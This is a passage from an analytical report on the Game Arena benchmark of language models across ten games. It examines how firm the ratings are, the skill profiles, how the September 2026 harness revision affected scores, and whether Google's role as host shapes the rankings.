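| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 361.1 | 354.3–368.1 | 9 | 7.24 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 356.1 | 348.6–363.5 | 9 | 13.17 |
| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 313.3 | 306.1–320.8 | 10 | 14.21 |
| 5 | GPT-5.5 | 283.6 | 276.5–290.1 | 10 | 24.82 |
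| 8 | Claude Opus 5 | 248.2 | 242.2–254.1 | 9 | 17.26 |
| 13 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 221.8 | 215.9–228.4 | 10 | 8.25 |
| 23 | Gemini 3 Flash | 177.6 | 171.4–183.9 | 10 | 5.00 |
| 24 | GPT-5.2 | 176.8 | 169.9–183.2 | 10 | 7.86 |
| 39 | GPT-6 Luna | 77.8 | 69.4–86.0 | 9 | 0.13 |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the runner-up, Gemini 4 Argon, by 63 points, so it should score about 59% against Argon over many episodes spread across the games. It should score about 88% against GPT-6 Luna, which is in last place. The order of Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 is uncertain, since they are only five points apart and their intervals overlap. The results clearly separate only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbours in the ranking.

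Gemini 4 Argon costs about a quarter as much per turn as Gemini 4 Carbon, and GPT-6.1 Sol, in sixth place with a rating of 278, costs less than a tenth as much. Claude Fable 5.2 costs more than Gemini 4 Argon and has a slightly lower rating. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model, ranks last.

### How firm the top places are

None of the top three models has a poker rating. This may help the two Gemini models' rankings, since some of Google's earlier models were among the worst at poker. As a rough estimate, if the unified rating were a simple average of ten game ratings, Gemini 4 Carbon would have to finish about 570 points behind Gemini 4 Argon in poker to lose its lead. That is very unlikely, since the existing poker ratings span only 439 points. But Claude Fable 5.2 would need to finish only about 45 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon in poker to take second place.

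The choice of games is another concern, because half of the ten are two-player board games with no hidden information. If they reward much the same ability, that ability has half the weight in the ranking, and adding another such game would increase its share. Liu and colleagues had shown that Elo-based ratings are sensitive to this kind of redundancy. Three of those researchers also worked on the November paper, which acknowledges that equal weights do not account for how much the games overlap.

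Plomecka and colleagues checked how much the weighting affects the order by trying six other ways of combining the results, such as averaging each model's place in the separate games. Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra remained the top four under five of the six. The sixth gave equal weight to each category of game and put GPT-5.5 fourth, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The original top four also stayed on top whichever single game the organisers removed. Some lower-ranked models moved by as many as five places.

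The exact ratings are less reliable than the order, because they depend on which opponents the scheduler chooses. When the organisers simulated removing a model and adding it back, the top three models came back with ratings 61 to 71 points lower, a drop about as large as Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over second place.

A model that is 400 points ahead of an opponent in one game but only 100 points ahead in the unified ratings can expect to score 91% in that game, while the unified ratings predict 64%. Each episode of that game therefore pushes its unified rating up. The simulated scheduler usually stopped such matchups after two episodes, whereas the live one had played about seven on average. This left the strongest models with fewer easy wins, so their ratings moved towards the middle.

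The published intervals are only about 15 points wide because they account for luck in the recorded games but not for this effect. Gemini 4 Carbon remained first in every check above, but the 59% figure is less precise than its interval suggests. Gemini 4 Carbon also never played the six older models that Game Arena retired in October, including o3, so its rating relative to them is based entirely on results against other opponents.

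### What the games demand

A single rating doesn't show what a model is good at, so Plomecka and colleagues also drew up skill profiles. Fifteen AI researchers scored the games from 0 to 5 on how much each demands six kinds of reasoning. Planning is looking ahead to later turns, and tactical reasoning deals with immediate threats and constraints. Spatial reasoning concerns the layout of the board. Belief reasoning means working out hidden facts, social reasoning means working out what other players think and want, and language covers the meaning of words. These are the average scores for four of the games:

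| Game | Planning | Tactical | Spatial | Belief | Social | Language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 4.93 | 4.13 | 3.87 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Poker | 2.93 | 2.73 | 0.80 | 4.93 | 4.07 | 0.80 |
| Bargaining | 2.14 | 2.00 | 0.29 | 4.14 | 4.14 | 1.14 |
| Word Association | 1.22 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 3.11 | 3.89 | 4.56 |

Poker has the highest belief score of the ten games and one of the highest social scores. This supports Google's description of poker as a test of reasoning under uncertainty, although the scores are judgements about the rules and don't measure what models do. The suite also has a gap in language, since Word Association is the only game with a language score above 1.14. Werewolf, which consists mostly of conversation, would probably score high on language and social reasoning.

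The researchers were volunteers with an interest in games, and each skipped the games they didn't know. All 15 scored chess and poker, but only three scored Lines of Action and the Coin Game. The group agreed well on chess, less well on poker and poorly on Dark Hex.

To build a model's profile, the organisers multiply its average winning margin in each game by each of the game's six skill scores, then average the results for each skill across the games. If a model's average chance of winning is one percentage point above 50% in chess and one point below in poker, its planning score from these two games is (4.93 − 2.93)/2 = 1.00, and its belief score is (0.47 − 4.93)/2 = −2.23. The organisers then rescale the results so that the lowest model in each skill gets 0 and the highest gets 1, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that a model lacks the skill completely.

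The calculation does not measure skills directly, so a model that wins at chess gets credit for planning whether it planned its moves or remembered them. Gemini 4 Carbon scores at the top of the range for all six skills, including belief reasoning, although it has no result in poker, the game that demands belief reasoning most. Some games also influence the profiles much more than others. The organisers compress the ratings before calculating the margins, and the compressed ratings span less than 1 point in one game and almost 10 in another. The game with the widest span can move a profile about 16 times as far as the one with the narrowest, even if the researchers gave both games the same scores.

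### Two models with nearly equal ratings

When the ranking had 23 models, Claude Opus 5 was rated 247.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol 243.3. Neither model had changed by November, but the gap between them had grown from 4 points to 26 because they had played new opponents.

A 26-point lead gives Claude Opus 5 an expected score of 54% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models played 378 episodes against each other in nine games, since Claude Opus 5 has no rating in Word Association. The last column compares how much reasoning they wrote per turn in the records that the organisers examined:

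| Game | Opus 5 wins | Draws | Sol wins | Opus 5's share of points | Who reasoned more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | Opus 5, 2.9 times |
| Lines of Action | 14 | 1 | 3 | 81% | Opus 5, 1.7 times |
| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | Opus 5, 2.1 times |
| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 | 78% | Opus 5, 2.8 times |
| Dark Hex | 25 | 0 | 15 | 62.5% | Opus 5, 3.0 times |
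| Coin Game | 7 | 26 | 7 | 50% | Opus 5, 3.0 times |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 | 41% | Sol, 2.2 times |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 | 36% | Sol, 2.1 times |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0% | Opus 5, 1.1 times |

Claude Opus 5 scored an average of 59% if every game counts equally, not far from the predicted 54%. If every episode counts equally, it scored 50%, because more than half of the episodes were poker matches. The unified rating is therefore a reasonable summary of the average.

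The unified rating, however, is a poor predictor of results in individual games. Only the Coin Game result came within five percentage points of the predicted 54%. Luck can't explain a spread this wide. If Claude Opus 5 had a 54% chance in each chess game, it would lose eight in a row only about once in 500 attempts. The separate chess and poker ratings are much more accurate. They predict that Claude Opus 5 would score 7% in chess and 44% in poker, close to its actual scores of 0% and 41%.

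Plomecka and colleagues explain the pattern with the skill profiles. Claude Opus 5 scores higher on planning, tactical and spatial reasoning, and it won every board game without hidden information except chess. GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher on belief, social and language reasoning, and it won at poker and bargaining. But the organisers calculated the profiles from the results in these same games, so some agreement is inevitable. The profiles also don't explain the result in chess, which has the highest planning score of any game but was Claude Opus 5's heaviest loss. Nor do they explain why the Coin Game ended level, since the researchers rated belief and social reasoning at 4 out of 5 for that game.

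The amount of reasoning each model wrote fits the results at least as well. In eight of the nine games, one model wrote at least 1.7 times as much reasoning per turn as the other. The model that wrote more won seven of those games and tied the Coin Game. In chess the two wrote similar amounts, so something else must explain GPT-5.6 Sol's eight wins. The differences in the other games may partly reflect how much effort each model puts into a type of game under its default settings, rather than its best play. Researchers could test this by replaying the matches with the same reasoning budget for both models.

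Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one strength can summarise a model's play across all ten games and that these strengths form a consistent order. They propose to study statistical models that relax this assumption. Until then, someone choosing between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 for negotiation would learn more from the bargaining ranking, where they are 12th and 30th, than from the unified ranking, which puts Claude Opus 5 five places ahead.

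## How Google's choices as host affect the rankings

Kelly's announcement calls Game Arena an "independent, public benchmarking platform". It is public, but "independent" is harder to defend when Google owns the platform and makes Gemini. Chess.com's report on the first exhibition, *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*, called it "Google's Kaggle Game Arena". Kaggle and Google DeepMind don't act as a check on each other. The November paper by Plomecka and colleagues lists Google DeepMind as an affiliation for all 24 authors and Kaggle for 19 of them.

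How far to trust the results depends on what outsiders can check and how much decisions that only Google makes can change a rating. Google's ownership of Game Arena doesn't in itself make the results wrong.

### What outsiders can check

When Google launched the platform, it promised two safeguards. The harnesses and game environments would be open source, and an all-play-all schedule would determine the rankings.

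Google kept the first promise. Anyone can install the harness code, although Google DeepMind's quick-start guide includes a demonstration only for chess. The Werewolf code is also public. Kaggle publishes a dataset of poker matches, but it was last updated on 8 October, while the data for the other nine games in the combined ranking run to 11 November.

The second promise held for the early rankings, but the ten-game ranking uses a scheduler that skips most of the games. This change gives Google no obvious advantage, because the scheduler's published rule depends on results and not on who made a model.

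An outsider can use the records to recompute the ratings and catch errors in the calculations. Finding out how a model would have done with a different prompt requires new games, which are expensive. At an average of $35.51 per poker match, replaying one pair's full allowance of 200 matches would cost about $7,100. Replaying a pair's 40 chess games would cost about $330.

### What Google still decides

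Google chooses the games, the prompts, the models, their reasoning settings and the scoring method. Gemini 3 Pro led Werewolf on every measure the organisers tried, but first place in the ten-game ranking depends on the scoring method. Ranking models by their average place in the games they played would put Gemini 4 Argon first at 4.8, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 5.4.

The reasoning settings could also affect the rankings. Game Arena runs each model at its developer's default, and these defaults differ widely. Gemini 4 Carbon used between 3 and 13 times as many tokens per turn as Claude Fable 5.2, depending on the game. Anthropic could raise its default, or Google could lower its own, without changing the underlying model. More reasoning doesn't always improve results, so it is unclear how the two models would compare on equal token budgets.

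Google also has more opportunity to test the setup on its own models. When the organisers balanced the Werewolf rules, they had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight seats. The rules don't necessarily favour Gemini 3 Pro, but nobody checked whether they are equally balanced when Claude or GPT models play all the seats.

### The harness revision of September 2026

The best evidence on how much the setup matters comes from a change that the organisers made themselves. On 28 September 2026 they entered eight models again under an updated harness and replayed their games, 34,725 episodes in all. Plomecka and colleagues published the ratings from before and after. The last column gives each model's place among the 23 models that were in the ranking both times:

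| Model | Old rating | New rating | Change | Place among the 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6 | 146.9 | +101.3 | 21st → 13th |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 94.9 | +94.9 | 23rd → 20th |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.9 | 178.2 | +81.3 | 15th → 8th |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 100.3 | +76.4 | 22nd → 19th |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 144.2 | 201.4 | +57.2 | 11th → 6th |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.8 | 122.4 | +53.6 | 18th → 15th |
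| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 161.0 | 201.4 | +40.4 | 8th → 7th |
| Grok 4.3 | 60.3 | 80.9 | +20.6 | 20th → 23rd |

All eight ratings rose. A shift in the zero point can't explain this, because the organisers held the average rating of the other 15 models fixed. Those 15 kept their old entries, and only two of their 105 pairs swapped places. None of their ratings moved by more than 27 points.

New opponents may account for a small part of the gains. Sixteen models joined between the two rankings, and among the 15 unchanged models, the strongest tended to lose a few points and the weakest to gain a few. A straight line fitted to those changes predicts a gain of about 22 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. They gained 95 and 101, so most of the rise probably came from the new harness.

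A Game Arena rating therefore measures a model together with its harness. Under the old setup, Gemini 3 Flash led Claude Opus 4.8 by 76 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 61% for Gemini against Claude. After the revision they were level, although neither model had changed. The published 95% intervals don't account for the choice of harness.

It is unclear how far this applies to other models. The paper doesn't explain what the update changed, why these eight models needed it, or which games produced the gains. If the organisers picked these models because they had trouble with the old harness, the effect on a typical model would be smaller. None of the eight is from OpenAI. Claude Fable 5.2 entered the ranking after the revision, so there is no reason to add 80 points to its rating and put it ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon.

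Even with the new harness, the older Claude models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) still hold the last three places in chess.

None of this shows that Google set out to hold its rivals back. The old harness also seems to have lowered two Gemini models' ratings by 40 points or more, and the revision helped Anthropic most. Google paid for the new games and published both sets of ratings, which it would have had little reason to do if it were hiding a rigged test. But a setup can favour its host by accident. Until late September, five Anthropic models had ratings that were probably too low, which would have made Gemini 3 Flash look too strong by comparison. The comparison between the two sets of ratings covers only the ten-game ranking, so it is unknown whether a similar problem affected the February results.

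### Google's places across games and dates

The choice of games also affects how strong Google looks:

| Date | Ranking | First place | Places of Google's models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Chess exhibition | o3 | 3rd; the other lost in the quarter-finals |
| February 2026 | Chess | Gemini 3 Pro | 1, 2 |
| February 2026 | Werewolf | Gemini 3 Pro | 1, 2 of 8 |
| February 2026 | Poker, by chips won | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash 6th of 10; Gemini 3 Pro also lost chips overall |
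| October 2026 | Poker, by matches won | GPT-6 Astra | 5, 10, 11, 22, 27, 28 of 28 |
| November 2026 | Chess | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 11, 12 of 39 |
| November 2026 | Checkers | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1, 4, 11, 13, 16, 20, 23, 24 of 39 |
| November 2026 | Four in a Row | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1, 2, 5, 8, 10, 11, 13, 29 of 39 |
| November 2026 | Lines of Action | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1, 3, 15, 17, 22, 23, 25, 36 of 39 |
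| November 2026 | Bargaining | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1, 5, 13, 16, 18, 22, 23, 33 of 39 |
| November 2026 | Word Association | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1, 2, 9, 11, 12, 15, 18, 21 of 37 |
| November 2026 | Dark Hex | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 11, 14, 15 of 39 |
| November 2026 | Coin Game | GPT-5.5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10, 16 of 39 |
| November 2026 | Dots and Boxes | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5, 9, 13, 20, 21, 27, 28, 39 of 39 |
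| November 2026 | All ten games | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1, 2, 7, 10, 12, 17, 18, 23 of 39 |

If a model's maker didn't affect its rank, Google's eight models would average 20th of 39. They average 6th in chess and about 7th in the Coin Game and Dark Hex, but 20th in Dots and Boxes. Google's six poker entrants average 17th of 28, slightly worse than the 14.5 expected if the maker made no difference. A host that wanted to favor Gemini could have based a ranking on chess, the Coin Game and Dark Hex.

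Google's choice of games did not favor its own models. It included poker, where they are weak, and left out Werewolf, where they had led. Google may have avoided two poor results because Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have no poker ratings, but nine models from other companies have none either.

Gemini 4 Carbon is first in six of its nine games, second in Dark Hex and the Coin Game, and last in Dots and Boxes. Gemini 4 Argon is fifth in Dots and Boxes and is rated 613 points higher than Carbon, which gives it an expected score of 97% when the two play. Carbon also used more than twice as many tokens per turn in that game as any other model. Plomecka and colleagues give no cause for Carbon's poor result, but the stored games may show one.

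Google published o3's win in the first chess ranking, GPT-5.2's win in poker and its own flagship's last place. These losses are good evidence that Google doesn't invent or suppress results. They are weaker evidence that the setup is fair, because a harness can take 80 points from a rival and still leave it ahead in some games.

### The claim that Gemini led every ranking

The Decoder reported that the two Gemini 3 models led "all rankings". This was true of chess and Werewolf, the two rankings that Google released with its announcement. The article had just named poker as one of the two new games, so a reader would naturally assume that the claim covered poker too. Google had promised the poker ranking for 4 February, and GPT-5.2 finished first in it.

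The Decoder was responsible for the mistake, since Kelly had stated plainly when the poker ranking would appear, but Google's timing made the mistake easier to make. The organisers already had at least a provisional poker ranking, so they may well have known on 2 February that Gemini wasn't in front. Waiting for the tournament final is an ordinary way to keep an audience in suspense, but it also meant that journalists had two Google wins and no loss to report on the first day.

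### Developers missing from the ranking

*Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* lists models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in the first exhibition, and a DeepSeek model was still in the chess ranking in early 2026. The ten-game ranking includes neither company, so "first place" there means first among the models of four American companies. The paper gives no reason for the omission.

User votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which has no connection to Game Arena, give a rough idea of which models are missing from Game Arena. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site, Meta's Muse Wonder was third on Arena's overall ranking in mid-November, ahead of every Anthropic model. The leading Chinese models, from Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu, were between 20th and 28th, about 40 points behind the leaders. If game strength closely follows user votes, the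 missing Chinese models would probably not rival Gemini 4 Carbon, but Muse Wonder might belong near the top. But the two can differ widely, as with Claude Opus 4.6, which was among Arena's top eight and is 27th on Game Arena.

The same votes offer some support for Google's lead, in a ranking that Google doesn't run. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon were first and second there too, with 1526 and 1522 points, a difference within the margin of error. But *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that in Arena's ranking of AI agents, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting was first, Gemini 4 Carbon fourth and Gemini 4 Argon eleventh. Arena prints the effort setting next to each model's name, which Game Arena's published tables don't do.
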